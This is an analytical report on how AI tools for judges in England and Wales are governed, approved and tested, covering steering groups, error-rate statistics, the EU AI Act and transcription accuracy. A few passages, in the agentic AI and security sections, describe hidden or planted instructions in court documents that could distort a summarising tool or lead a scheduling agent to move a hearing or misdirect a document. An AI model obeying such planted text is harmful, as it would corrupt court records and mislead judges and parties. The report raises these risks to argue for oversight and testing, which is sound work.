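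The responsible body depends on the task. If a leadership judge uses Copilot to summarise evidence, the panel is responsible. If the same judge uses it to sort emails about staffing, that is administration, and the ICO can investigate. The ICO also supervises the administrative work of HMCTS and the ministry, so a single leak from a shared system could involve both the panel and the ICO.

The difference also affects what happens after a mistake. The Upper Tribunal said that lawyers who upload confidential documents to a public chatbot should be referred to the ICO. Under the guidance, judges who accidentally disclose confidential information should contact their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report a data incident if the information includes personal data.

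The UK GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a structured study of the risks to the people whose data a system will handle, before any high-risk processing begins. Sackman told Parliament that the judges' Copilot had undergone one. She gave this answer seven months after Copilot Chat arrived on judges' devices and did not date the assessment, so her answer does not establish that the assessment was done before the tool arrived.

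### The Law Society's warning on agentic AI

Copilot Chat mostly responds to judges' prompts. Agentic AI systems set goals, plan actions and carry them out without human instruction, according to the Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*. The society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published a second report in October 2026, days before the judges issued their position statement. This report covers agents in courts, tribunals and alternative dispute resolution. Its researchers reviewed developments in China, the United States, Estonia and the UK, and interviewed 19 people working at the forefront of legal AI and 11 experts in the justice system.

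*Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) covers research which found that the justice system was not yet using agentic AI, but that the conditions for it were developing. The researchers' main concern about the courts was administration. Agents could predict demand, prioritise cases and allocate resources, and might eventually connect case management, scheduling and communication in a "self-driving justice system". Automated systems that few people understand or can challenge could then make influential decisions. The researchers also warned that software that routinely selects authorities and ranks arguments could shape what judges regard as a reasonable decision.

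These predictions are based largely on interviews. The concern about ranking applies even without agents, because an ordinary research assistant that always listed the same five cases first could have that effect.

The three technical conditions would, however, give less protection with agents. An agent that schedules hearings needs access to the case system, judges' calendars and probably email, and disabling web access would not restrict what it did inside those systems. Hidden text would also be more dangerous. It can distort what a judge reads from a summarising tool, but it might cause a scheduling agent to move a hearing or send a document to the wrong person before anybody had checked. The judges' guidance has defined an AI agent since April 2025 but gives no specific advice on using one. Before a court adopted an agent, somebody would have to decide which actions it could take without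 a person's approval.

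## Who approves a tool and on what grounds

Before a court could use a scheduling agent, the judiciary's central steering group would need to assess it. According to Scottish Legal News, the group oversees AI tools for judges from development to deployment, and considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can proceed. It also provides a route for escalating concerns. HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice run separate checks.

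### The steering group

Birss chairs the group as lead judge for AI, and since November he has also been Master of the Rolls, which gives the group considerable authority with officials. But he now leads the whole civil justice system, and senior judges take on leadership roles in addition to their cases, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary noted in *The Lady Chief Justice's Report 2025* (2025). If every new use of AI has to go through the group, the group will rely heavily on the officials who prepare its papers.

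Neither Scottish Legal News nor Rose reports who else belongs to the group, how often it meets or whether it publishes its decisions. Membership matters because the five grounds call for different expertise. Judges are well placed to assess whether a tool is fair to both sides, but few could test whether it would follow a hidden instruction.

The judiciary has named the members of such a body before. In 2019 Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, set up a ten-person advisory group on AI under Richard Susskind, a writer on legal technology. Its members included Vos and Lord Neuberger, a former president of the Supreme Court, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Lord Chief Justice sets up advisory group for judiciary on Artificial Intelligence*. That group only gave advice, but the present one has a say in whether judges may use a product, so the public has more reason to know who sits on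 it.

In an invented example of what the five grounds might involve, HMCTS proposes software that builds chronologies in care cases, where a local authority asks the family court to protect a child.

- **Legal:** whether the court may process the records in this way, and whether the parents would still have a fair hearing.
- **Ethical:** whether the software treats families evenly, or lists every police visit and leaves out the appointments a parent kept.
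- **Operational:** whether it can handle a 2,000-page bundle, and whether a judge can check the chronology faster than a clerk could write one.
- **Security:** who can log in, and what happens if a document contains planted instructions.
- **Data protection:** who can open the chronology later, and when the system deletes it.

Scottish Legal News does not list accuracy as a separate ground, but accuracy would affect at least the first three grounds it lists. It does not list cost either, presumably because the government pays.

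### From proposal to later review

It is not clear who may propose a tool. Officials have started some projects, including the ministry's Crown Court assistants. HMCTS told lawyers' representatives in December 2025 that it chooses uses for AI based on business needs, and that these uses include document processing, anonymising judgments, transcription and help with judges' tasks (HMCTS, *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary*, 2025).

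The group then assesses the tool. Scottish Legal News says this happens before a product or use "can proceed", which could mean before a pilot or only before general use. The group oversees testing as well as deployment, so it probably considers a tool before the pilot. That would be safer, because a trial of the chronology software on real care files would expose children's records to the same risks as full deployment, though it would involve fewer records.

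The next stage is a pilot, but nobody has reported who chooses the courts, how long a pilot lasts or what result would count as failure. If no standard is set in advance, the people running a pilot could respond to disappointing results by recommending a longer pilot.

Judges may use only approved tools, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News says who approves them or whether there is a public list. Immigration tribunal judges have been trained on a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to use it for preparing hearings and writing decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. It can produce case outlines and summaries but cannot analyse evidence. This approval therefore covers one product, a particular group of judges and certain tasks. If other approvals work the same way, the chronology software would need a fresh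 assessment before a criminal judge could use it.

Suppliers can also change a product after approval. Four months after Copilot Chat reached judges' devices, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5 model to Copilot. A replacement model is arguably neither a new product nor a new use, but it may summarise the same bundle differently. The steering group could require suppliers to give notice of a change of model, and could then repeat the pilot's tests on the new version.

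Once the software is in use, somebody has to collect complaints so that repeated faults can be spotted. A judge in Leeds who finds that a chronology has left out a social worker's handwritten notes might treat it as a single mistake. If judges in Cardiff and Exeter report the same problem, the group can recognise a fault in the product. It has not been reported whether the group could then suspend the software, or whether lawyers and court staff can also use the escalation route.

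The judges have promised to keep their overall approach under review as the technology develops and as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks. HMCTS makes the clearest commitment on individual tools. It tests, reviews and monitors every AI tool before and after introducing it, according to *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, a post on the HMCTS blog (O'Reilly, 2026). Neither HMCTS nor the judges have given a fixed interval for these reviews.

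### The government's own checks

Three bodies now have almost the same name.

| Group | Who runs it | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| The judiciary's steering group | The lead judge for AI | Oversees AI tools for judges and assesses new products and uses |
| HMCTS AI steering group, set up in June 2025 | HMCTS | Assesses all AI tools as part of the agency's governance review |
| Ministry of Justice AI steering group | Senior leaders from across the ministry | Oversees the ministry's AI programme |

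HMCTS's *Strategic Engagement Group Meeting Chair's Summary* (2026) says that every AI tool goes through the HMCTS group's review. The chronology software would therefore face at least two assessments, one by the agency and one by the judges. HMCTS sorts the risks into legal and ethical matters, privacy and security, and public trust and legitimacy. These categories overlap heavily with the judges' five grounds. A second assessment can catch what the first missed, but the supplier's claims will go untested if each group assumes that the other has tested them.

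HMCTS's AI Adoption Plan says the agency will use AI only where it is appropriate, safe and controlled. O'Reilly's post divides each into three principles. An appropriate tool is lawful, proportionate and fair. Proportionate means AI will not make decisions where the fair administration of justice and judicial independence require human oversight. A safe tool is reliable, secure and explainable, and reliability includes being "grounded in our own data". A controlled tool is transparent, accountable and contestable, so people can find out about it, identify who is responsible for it and challenge its output.

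These principles are sensible but general. Almost any supplier could say that its product is fair and reliable, so their usefulness for approving tools depends largely on what evidence the HMCTS group asks for.

HMCTS has also changed how it describes the limits. In December 2025 it told the lawyers that its plans explicitly avoided judicial decision-making. Six months later O'Reilly wrote that AI may in future assist with "certain aspects of judicial decision-making", though judges would still make the final determinations. The later wording is closer to the position statement, which allows AI to support decisions, but it also opens up uses that HMCTS had ruled out.

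The Ministry of Justice works on a larger scale, because it is also responsible for prisons and probation. Its *AI action plan for justice* (2025), developed in consultation with the judiciary, created a Justice AI Unit under a chief AI officer. Its method, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", is to look for promising uses, try them out, and extend the successful ones. The roadmap on the plan's website put early pilots in 2025, wider use and integration into case handling in 2026, and system-wide integration in 2027.

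Project teams also have an ethics framework, which the ministry wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its five principles are sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and responsible use of data. The framework helps a team find problems with its own project, as the HMCTS principles do, but it does not give judges a say in the outcome.

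The ministry's principle of "build or buy once, use many times" saves money by using common products across the justice system, but it may be awkward for the courts. For example, a summarising tool designed for probation officers might highlight a defendant's risk of reoffending, which a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible should usually ignore. Judges would need either their own version or the power to change how the common one works.

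### Ministers, backlogs and judicial independence

Ministers have good reasons to want faster courts. At the end of 2025 the Crown Court had just over 80,000 open cases, 8% more than a year earlier, and the magistrates' courts had just under 380,000, a rise of 17%. Some defendants who are not in custody have trial dates in 2029 or 2030. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, gave these figures to the House of Lords Constitution Committee on 10 June 2026 (*Annual Evidence Session with the Lady Chief Justice*, 2026).

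The government also controls most of the money. In February 2026 Lammy promised more than £50m to continue digitising the county courts and £20m for a digital system in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly. Even the civil servants who work most closely with the judges, those in the Judicial Office, belong to the ministry. Sackman described the office, which bought the leadership judges' Copilot licences, as "an office of the Ministry of Justice".

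Ministers have described the roles of the ministry and the judiciary in different ways. In late 2025 they told Parliament that the independent judiciary had its own policies on AI. In 2026 Lammy said that AI could "augment" the work of judges but not replace them, and described the ministry as a place for testing and experimenting with safeguards (Law Gazette's *The lady chief justice says she expects 'enormous opportunities'*). Rose reported that Sackman went further in September, saying that the ministry was adopting transcription and case summarisation tools "for our judges". These statements are compatible if the ministry supplies the tools and judges decide whether to use them, but Sackman's remark makes adoption sound like the ministry's decision.

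The judges have responded by claiming the lead for themselves. The Law Gazette reported that Birss sat on a 2025 panel of senior jurists who agreed that the judiciary must lead the deployment of AI in the courts. The position statement, with its judge-led steering group, puts that view into practice. Carr does not dispute the government's aim. She has described AI as "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", and she told the committee that she was "cautiously positive" about it and expected it to help reduce backlogs.

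Carr's own examples show how hard it is to keep the two apart. She suggested that AI might in time predict which cases will "crack", meaning end without a trial, often because of a late guilty plea. Listing officers already make such forecasts so that courtrooms do not stand empty, and HMCTS is working on a related machine-learning tool to predict how long trials will last. A forecast of a guilty plea is useful for scheduling, but it would be damaging if the judge hearing the case also saw it, especially in the trials without a jury that the Courts and Tribunals Bill provides for. The system could avoid this by showing the forecast only to listing staff.

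The problem is more serious in immigration appeals because the government is a party to them, with the Home Office defending its refusal of asylum. Eastern Eye reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and the government wants to cut the time an appeal takes from 43 weeks to 24. A tool could favour the Home Office without anyone intending it to. If the standard instructions tell it to begin each summary with the refusal letter, the judge will read the government's account first in every case. The wording of those instructions may matter as much as the choice of product, so judges should write or approve them themselves.

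### Whether judges can refuse a tool

Judges can probably refuse a tool meant for their own use, even if HMCTS has already bought it. A tool without approval could be installed on every judge's laptop and still be off limits. It is less certain whether the steering group makes the final decision. Scottish Legal News says the group will assess the issues, which might mean that it decides or that it advises whoever does.

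The position statement does not bind ministers, however, and the group cannot cancel a contract. It has the most influence before the government signs one, because officials have little reason to buy software that judges will not use. HMCTS involves judges early in some projects. Judges sit on the board overseeing the replacement of CE-File, the electronic filing system of the High Court and other senior courts, and HMCTS listed involving judges early as one of the lessons of its last reform programme.

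It is harder for judges to refuse a tool that court staff use. HMCTS is developing software to sort incoming emails and expects it to save 7% of the staff time spent routing them by hand. There is no obvious reason why this software should need a judge's approval. But judges have a strong claim to control listing software, which helps decide when cases are heard, because the Constitutional Reform Act 2005 makes the Lady Chief Justice responsible for allocating work within the courts. The HMCTS listing programme therefore supports a national framework led by the judiciary.

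Funding decisions can also weaken a right of refusal in practice. If the ministry paid for AI transcripts and ended its contracts for human ones, judges who rejected the AI version might have no transcript at all. The group can also approve an excellent tool that nobody will fund. If talks with ministers failed, the Lady Chief Justice could use her power under the 2005 Act to put written representations before Parliament. She would be unlikely to do that over one piece of software, but might if ministers made courts depend on tools that the judges had rejected.

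### Judicial College training

The Judicial College trains judges, magistrates and tribunal members. It will continue to offer AI sessions in person and online, as well as guidance and recorded materials, according to Scottish Legal News. The Lady Chief Justice is responsible for judges' training, but under the 2005 Act she has to provide it within the resources the Lord Chancellor makes available.

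Training every judge will be difficult. Carr told the Lords committee that there were around 24,000 judges and "an enormous amount of pressure" on the college. Half a day's training each would take 12,000 days of judicial time, while the courts are trying to reduce their backlogs. Recorded materials need far fewer resources, but a judge can watch one without learning much.

Carr also said that judges are trained to look out for invented cases in the documents they receive. Using a summarising or chronology tool takes a different skill, noticing what the tool has left out. The pilots would provide the best material for teaching this. If the care-case software often missed handwritten notes, for example, judges could practise on a bundle in which the most important event appeared only in handwriting. It has not been reported whether training is compulsory, or whether judges must complete it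 before using an approved tool.

### New York's approved-tools policy

Under the interim AI policy that New York State's courts adopted in October 2025, judges and staff must have initial and continuing training and may use only AI tools approved by the courts' Division of Technology and Court Research (CADE Project, *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*). The policy grew out of a committee formed in April 2024 and applies to essentially every device the courts own (Law360, *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*). Joseph Zayas, the state's chief administrative judge, set up the committee to develop policies for responsible use (Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts, 2026). The main difference from England and Wales is that the New York courts run their own administration, so the division that approves a tool is not part of a government ministry.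 That avoids much of the independence problem, although the state legislature still approves the courts' budget. But New York leaves approval to a technology division, while in England and Wales a judge chairs the group that assesses the tools. A technology division may be better at finding security flaws, but a judge is more likely to notice that a summary always puts one side's case first.

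## What testing is required before judges rely on a tool

The judges have promised "robust testing" of the AI they adopt, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports a definition. The pilots are the best guide to what the phrase means. The judiciary ran them in controlled settings, starting with lower-risk uses, and tested reliability, human checking, the handling of sensitive material and what the statement calls "the safeguards necessary for operational use".

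A tool may not be worth having if its output needs a lot of checking. Suppose a clerk takes three hours to write a chronology from a 2,000-page bundle in a care case, and the software takes two minutes. If a judge then spends two and a half hours checking the software's version against the bundle, the court has saved only about half an hour and moved the work from a clerk to a judge.

"Controlled settings" could describe several arrangements, and neither outlet reports which one the judges chose. The safest is to run the software on closed cases, where a mistake cannot affect anybody and testers can compare the result with the chronology the court used. A pilot on live cases shows more about how busy judges behave, but somebody should prepare a conventional chronology as well.

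Starting with lower-risk uses is sensible, but a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. A judge can check a tool's plain-English rewrite of a two-page order against the original in a few minutes. A tool that builds a chronology has to find a handful of important events in thousands of pages, and its omissions are much harder to spot. The chronology tool therefore needs its own test, even if both tools use the same model.

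HMCTS has similarly promised "rigorous testing and evaluation" of all AI systems before it introduces them, according to Family Law's *HMCTS sets out plans to accelerate responsible use of AI in courts* (2025). Gary O'Reilly, HMCTS's chief technology officer, made the announcement, and his later blog post added that systems would be monitored after introduction. HMCTS does not appear to have explained publicly what makes a test rigorous.

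### What is public about the tests

No pass mark, sample size, test set or definition of error appears to be public for the AI tools that judges use. The judiciary and HMCTS also do not appear to have named an independent evaluator. They may have decided all of this internally.

*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), the full evidence review behind the Nuffield Foundation's warning about deployment, identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. Only seven had a publicly available evaluation. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had none. Sargeant cautions that organisations may have assessed their tools without publishing the results.

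HMCTS had seven of the tools, and the only one with an evaluation was technology-assisted review, which helps lawyers find the documents they must disclose to the other side. In a 2020 report on a pilot in the Business and Property Courts, 85% of the practitioners who responded said it had not saved costs, and about 42% said it had made disclosure less accurate. The respondents had chosen to take part, and the report did not test any single product, so it provides almost no evidence about software that a judge might use to read a bundle.

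Some tools have moved into general use without published test results. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress page, says the pilots of Judicial Transcribe were successful and reports its national rollout in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, but does not explain what counted as success. It gives more detail about a pilot at the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates the misuse of powers of attorney. The ministry is monitoring how accurately software categorises bank transactions, how much time it saves compared with manual work, and whether its output is consistent and usable, but the page gives no thresholds for these measures.

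Publishing a test plan in advance is practical, and it makes it harder to change the definition of success after seeing the results. For example, a charity, a council and two research bodies are running a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice. According to Sargeant, the trial's protocol dates from December 2025, and the team expects results in spring 2027.

The public evaluations are also not always independent. Of the seven that Sargeant found, government bodies carried out three on government tools, academics carried out three, and a supplier commissioned the other. Natalie Byrom argues in a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology by default, without adequate oversight (ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default*). A court that also relied on the supplier's own test results would have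 little basis for rejecting the product.

### What a test has to settle

Testers first need a precise description of the task. The care-case software, for example, could be described as listing every dated event relevant to the child's safety, with the source page for each, from bundles of up to 2,000 pages that include scanned and handwritten notes. "Builds chronologies" would be too vague, because it wouldn't show that a test on short, typed bundles is inadequate.

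Next they need to define a serious error. They could define it as any omission or misstatement that could change a finding or an order if the judge relied on it. A misspelt street name would not usually qualify, but a wrong date for a child's injury might if the child was with a grandparent on one date and with the father on the other. Lawyers and judges will sometimes disagree about what is serious, so at least two people should grade each chronology separately before comparing notes.

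Without such a definition, even a score that looks exact is hard to interpret. The Incubator for AI, a government unit, reported that 80% of the draft answers from Caddy, an assistant for Citizens Advice staff, were good enough to pass to advisers unchanged. Sargeant notes that the Incubator did not publish its definition of sufficient quality.

Estimates of the same product's accuracy can differ widely. In a study that Sargeant describes, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to several commercial legal research products and found that Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% of them. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, disputed the findings and put the product's accuracy at roughly 90%. With 202 questions, the margin of error on the 33% figure is about 6.5 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two sides probably used different questions or counted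 errors differently. The dispute dates from 2024, so neither figure shows how accurate the product is today.

Testers also have to look for errors rather than rely on users to report them. When the Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024, it asked users whether they had noticed any hallucinations. Of those who responded, 22% said they had and 43% said they had not, while the others were unsure or did not answer. The survey would have missed any invented fact that users believed. To check a chronology, testers would need to search the original bundle for missing events, which is slow and expensive.

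Testers should compare the software with human performance, because clerks and barristers also make mistakes in chronologies, especially when they are tired or have received the bundle the night before. If clerks omit something serious from 4% of chronologies and the software from 2%, refusing the software because it is imperfect could leave families worse off. Testers should give the clerks and the software the same bundles and hide the source of each chronology from the graders. They should also compare the kinds of mistake, since a clerk may be more likely to miss an event on page 1,700 and software may be more likely to attribute one sibling's injury to another.

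The test bundles should resemble the court's real work, including its difficult material. For care cases in England and Wales, they should contain poor scans, documents in Welsh, evidence that parents gave through an interpreter, and cases in which several family members share a name.

A tool's average score can hide worse performance for some groups. In an Australian study, Mistica and colleagues (2021) tested software that sorted requests for free legal help by area of law. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the software's labels that are right with the share of relevant requests it finds. The overall score was 0.671, but the score for older people was 0.540. In the category for employees and volunteers, the scores were 0.913 overall and 0.571 for older people. Sargeant, who describes the study, found no UK research that breaks down a justice tool's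 performance in this way.

Courts need a test of the software alone, to measure how often it makes mistakes, and a test with judges, to measure how many of those mistakes they miss when they check its output. A tool can perform well in the first test and still make the kind of error that people rarely notice.

In a Home Office trial of AI summaries of asylum interviews, specialists reviewed the summaries before caseworkers saw them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the asylum seekers, but it meant the trial could not show whether caseworkers would have caught those faults themselves. Sargeant found no evaluation of any UK deployment that examined whether human oversight works in practice.

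Testers could measure how well judges catch the software's errors by planting known errors in chronologies from closed cases. If judges find 45 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate in the test is 90%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If the software makes a serious error in 5% of chronologies and judges catch 90% of those errors, 0.5% of chronologies still contain a serious error after checking. The real figure may be higher, because judges who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they would in their ordinary work.

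### How many cases a test needs

A small test can find no serious errors even if the tool makes them fairly often. If the software's true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases will all be clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance is only 5%, so testers solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is reasonably large, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If testers check 30 chronologies and find no serious errors, the upper bound is therefore about 10%.

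| Cases, all without serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a tool with a 1% error rate produces this clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 74% |
| 100 | About 3% | 37% |
| 300 | About 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Practically zero |

A tool that makes no serious errors in 30 test cases could therefore still make one in almost one chronology in ten. Three hundred cases without a serious error lower that upper bound to about 1%. If the courts used the software in 10,000 cases a year, a 1% rate would still mean 100 chronologies with serious errors before any judge checked them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many a judge would catch and how many errors clerks make. Sargeant similarly argues that developers can reduce hallucination in language models but cannot eliminate it, so evaluators have to ask how much error, and of what kind, is acceptable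 in a particular legal setting.

The rule applies only to a test with no serious errors. If testers find one serious error in 300 cases, the upper bound on the serious error rate rises to about 1.6%. They should keep that case in the results even if they later fix the cause, because the repaired software is a new version and needs to be tested on fresh cases.

The cases must also be independent. Ten chronologies from each of 30 families provide less evidence than 300 unrelated cases, because the same social worker's handwriting or the same confusion between two brothers may recur in all ten. An error-free overall result also doesn't prove much about a small group within the sample. If only 30 of the 300 bundles contain important handwritten notes, the upper bound on the error rate for those bundles is still about 10%.

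Graders also miss errors. If they catch only half of the serious ones, the upper bound on the serious error rate after 300 apparently clean cases doubles to about 2%. Planting a few known errors in the test chronologies would give a rough idea of how often graders miss them.

Comparing software with clerks can require many more cases than the rule of three suggests. Testers would need roughly 2,300 chronologies from each, on separate sets of bundles, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. That is probably unrealistic for care cases. Giving both the same bundles would reduce the number of cases needed, and testers could also measure less serious errors, which are more common. But a pilot with a few dozen cases cannot establish that software avoids rare, serious mistakes as well as a clerk does. It can find obvious faults and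 show how long the checking takes, which may be reason enough to run one.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. The chronology software might use one program to turn scanned pages into text, a language model to pick out the events, and standard instructions to specify what the model should include. A change to any of these can alter the chronology. A pilot's results may be out of date after an update like the addition of GPT-5 to Copilot.

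A new model may be better on average but worse at something the court needs. For example, it might write shorter, clearer entries but merge two injuries that happened two days apart. Strictly, the 300 clean cases from the old version set no upper bound on the new version's error rate. They are still useful evidence if the change was small, but the court may not be able to tell whether it was. The model was undisclosed for 26 of the 45 tools Sargeant mapped, so an outsider could not tell when it changed.

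Courts can reduce the work of retesting by keeping a permanent set of test bundles with agreed lists of the important events. When the supplier updates the model, testers run the old and new versions on the same bundles and concentrate on the differences. They should not give the supplier the test set, because the supplier could adjust the software to do well on those bundles. They also need to add recent cases regularly and protect the children's records as carefully as the original files. A contract could let the court stay on the old version until it has tested the replacement, although suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

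The judges have committed to keep their approach under review as everyday use reveals new risks, which implies some testing after approval. The most dangerous errors are those that nobody notices, so judges can hardly learn about new risks from everyday use unless somebody checks a sample of what the tools produce. A committee could satisfy a narrow reading of the commitment by rereading the policy once a year, but that would not reveal such errors.

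The sample need not be large. Suppose an update to the chronology software raises the share of chronologies with serious errors to 5%. If testers check 25 randomly chosen chronologies every month, they have about a 72% chance of including at least one faulty chronology in the first month. Regular sampling also catches problems the supplier did not cause. A local authority may introduce a new form that the software misreads, or judges may check less carefully after a year of using the software without trouble.

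Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports a rule requiring a new test when a tool's model changes. Such a rule would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which would be tested soon afterwards.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets testing requirements for court AI, but it does not bind the English courts because the UK left the EU before the Act was passed. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. This includes systems that other people use on a judge's behalf.

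The requirements for these systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

Under article 9, the supplier must test a high-risk system before anyone puts it into service, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. For chronology software, a suitable threshold might be 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1%, which would require at least 300 test cases with no serious errors. Other articles require the supplier to use sufficiently representative test data, state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes helping them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it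 enough.

The Act does not set a pass mark for courts. The supplier chooses a threshold appropriate to the system's purpose and, for court systems, assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The English scheme is stronger on this point because a steering group led by a judge assesses each tool. But the Act requires the measures and thresholds to be defined before testing, and the judges have published no such requirement for their pilots.

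The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the model could qualify, but might not if the supplier had planned for it. A court that wanted a retest after every change of model would still need to put that in its contract.

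The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude software from the high-risk rules if it does purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Their examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. The redaction tool that Birss described and HMCTS's email-sorting software would therefore probably be exempt if an EU court used them.

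Certain narrow or preparatory tasks are also exempt, as is improving work that a person has already completed, provided the system poses no significant risk of harm. Birss's use of AI to find inconsistencies in his draft judgments might qualify. Chronology software is a harder case because, although its supplier could call it preparatory, a chronology that left out the appointments a parent had kept could influence whether the child went home. If the software also scored each parent's reliability, it would be profiling them, and the exemption would not apply. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

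## Testing of transcription tools

Transcription is easier to test than chronology building because, when a recording is clear, testers can tell whether almost every word is correct. They also have a standard measure, the word error rate.

### From speech to transcript

A transcript depends on the recording, and some courts record hearings badly or not at all. In a 2026 Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the MP Robbie Moore said that some courtrooms still used tape recorders. Magistrates' courts do not yet record their hearings, though the Courts and Tribunals Bill will require them to. Even where a hearing is recorded, a witness who turns away from the microphone will be harder to hear, which affects every later stage of transcription.

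Speech recognition software looks for the most probable sequence of words to fit the sounds. This helps with unclear speech but also makes mistakes look natural. Lauren Harrington, who researches criminal justice transcripts at the University of York, gave an example to the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025) inquiry. A speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the software wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." Harrington writes in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that errors that make grammatical sense are probably the hardest to spot.

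The next step is to label the speakers. Software can group stretches of speech by voice or, if each microphone has its own channel, by microphone. When someone says a short "yes" over the end of a question, the software can easily attribute it to the wrong person.

Someone then has to correct the draft against the recording and remove anything the court has ordered to stay private. In the Crown Court, private contractors produce the whole transcript by hand, apply any reporting restrictions, and usually certify that the document is a complete and accurate record. The certificate makes the contractor answerable for the transcript, but its reliability depends on how well the contractor checked the transcript against the audio. A judge must approve the release of a transcript to a member of the public.

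### Word error rate

To calculate the word error rate, testers prepare a careful reference transcript and line up the software's version with it. They count the words that the software replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions):

**Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken**

At 150 words a minute, an hour of evidence contains 9,000 words. A 2% word error rate means 180 errors, or three a minute.

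The formula gives every error the same weight. One of Harrington's speakers said "Touch wood we'll be alright", which the software transcribed as "Touch wood with we alright". Two of the five words are wrong, so the error rate for that sentence is 40%. Harrington also points out that leaving out one word can turn "I did not do it" into "I did do it". That is one deletion in five words, so the false confession has an error rate of 20%, half that of the harmless mistake. Over the whole hour, the missing "not" adds about 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

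A reader who sees "with we alright" can tell that the transcript is wrong and check the recording, but a reader who sees "I did do it" in place of "I didn't do it" has no obvious reason to check. "Can" and "can't" also sound very similar in fast speech, as do "fifteen" and "fifty".

The word error rate also does not measure whether words are attributed to the right speaker. A barrister might suggest to a defendant, "You were in the car", and the software might attribute the words to the defendant's friend, who is giving evidence against him. If every word is transcribed correctly, the error rate is zero, even though the transcript contains an accusation that the friend never made. A useful court test would report mistakes in negatives, numbers, names and speaker labels separately. It would also state the counting rules, because a tool that leaves out every "um" will score worse if hesitations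 count as words.

### The Immigration and Asylum Chamber pilot

HMCTS ran a 12-week pilot in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber to see whether AI transcripts of hearings and oral judgments could help judges prepare and write their decisions. In its 2025 action plan, the Ministry of Justice called the early findings encouraging and said any expansion would depend on funding, according to Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*.

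The ministry also said the technology could provide transcripts where none existed. For many hearings, the realistic alternative was therefore the judge's notes rather than a contractor's transcript. Even a transcript with three errors a minute would preserve far more of the evidence than a judge's handwritten notes. But a fluent transcript looks like a complete record even when it is not, while judges know their notes are incomplete.

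HMCTS finished its testing in the chamber at the start of 2025. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a written answer to Parliament, Sackman (2026) said the work showed "strong accuracy" and potential efficiency gains, but gave no figures. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists less note-taking, faster preparation of decisions and more time engaging with the parties among the early results. A judge could get all of these benefits while working from a transcript with a wrong date, which in an asylum appeal can make a truthful person's account look inconsistent.

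The required accuracy, the number of hearings, the error rate and any comparison with contracted transcribers appear to be unpublished. It is also unclear whether the pilot used Justice Transcribe, the ministry's in-house tool, or an earlier product.

The current position is also unclear. On its progress page, the ministry reports a national rollout in the chamber of a tool it calls Judicial Transcribe, while the Justice AI Unit still describes the use of Justice Transcribe in courts as a pilot. The names may refer to the same software, and one of the pages may be out of date.

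In January 2026 Sackman promised that any expansion would include "robust processes" for identifying, challenging and correcting errors. She repeated the promise in March and said the ministry had not published an estimate of how much time transcribing hearings would save (Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*). If the chamber now uses the tool nationally, appellants already need a way to get a transcript corrected, but no such process appears to be public.

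### The Crown Court study of Justice Transcribe

On 14 April 2026 the government announced an HMCTS-led study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts while reducing time and cost. The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* presents the study mainly as a way to help victims, who can pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for a transcript.

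Contractors' transcripts must be 99.5% accurate, and the ministry is aiming for "a similar level" from AI, according to Sackman's (2025) answer, *Law Reporting*. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the contractors' standard allows 45 errors in an hour of evidence. An accuracy of 99%, which could also be called "similar", would allow 90. Sackman did not define accuracy in that answer or say how often contractors achieve 99.5%.

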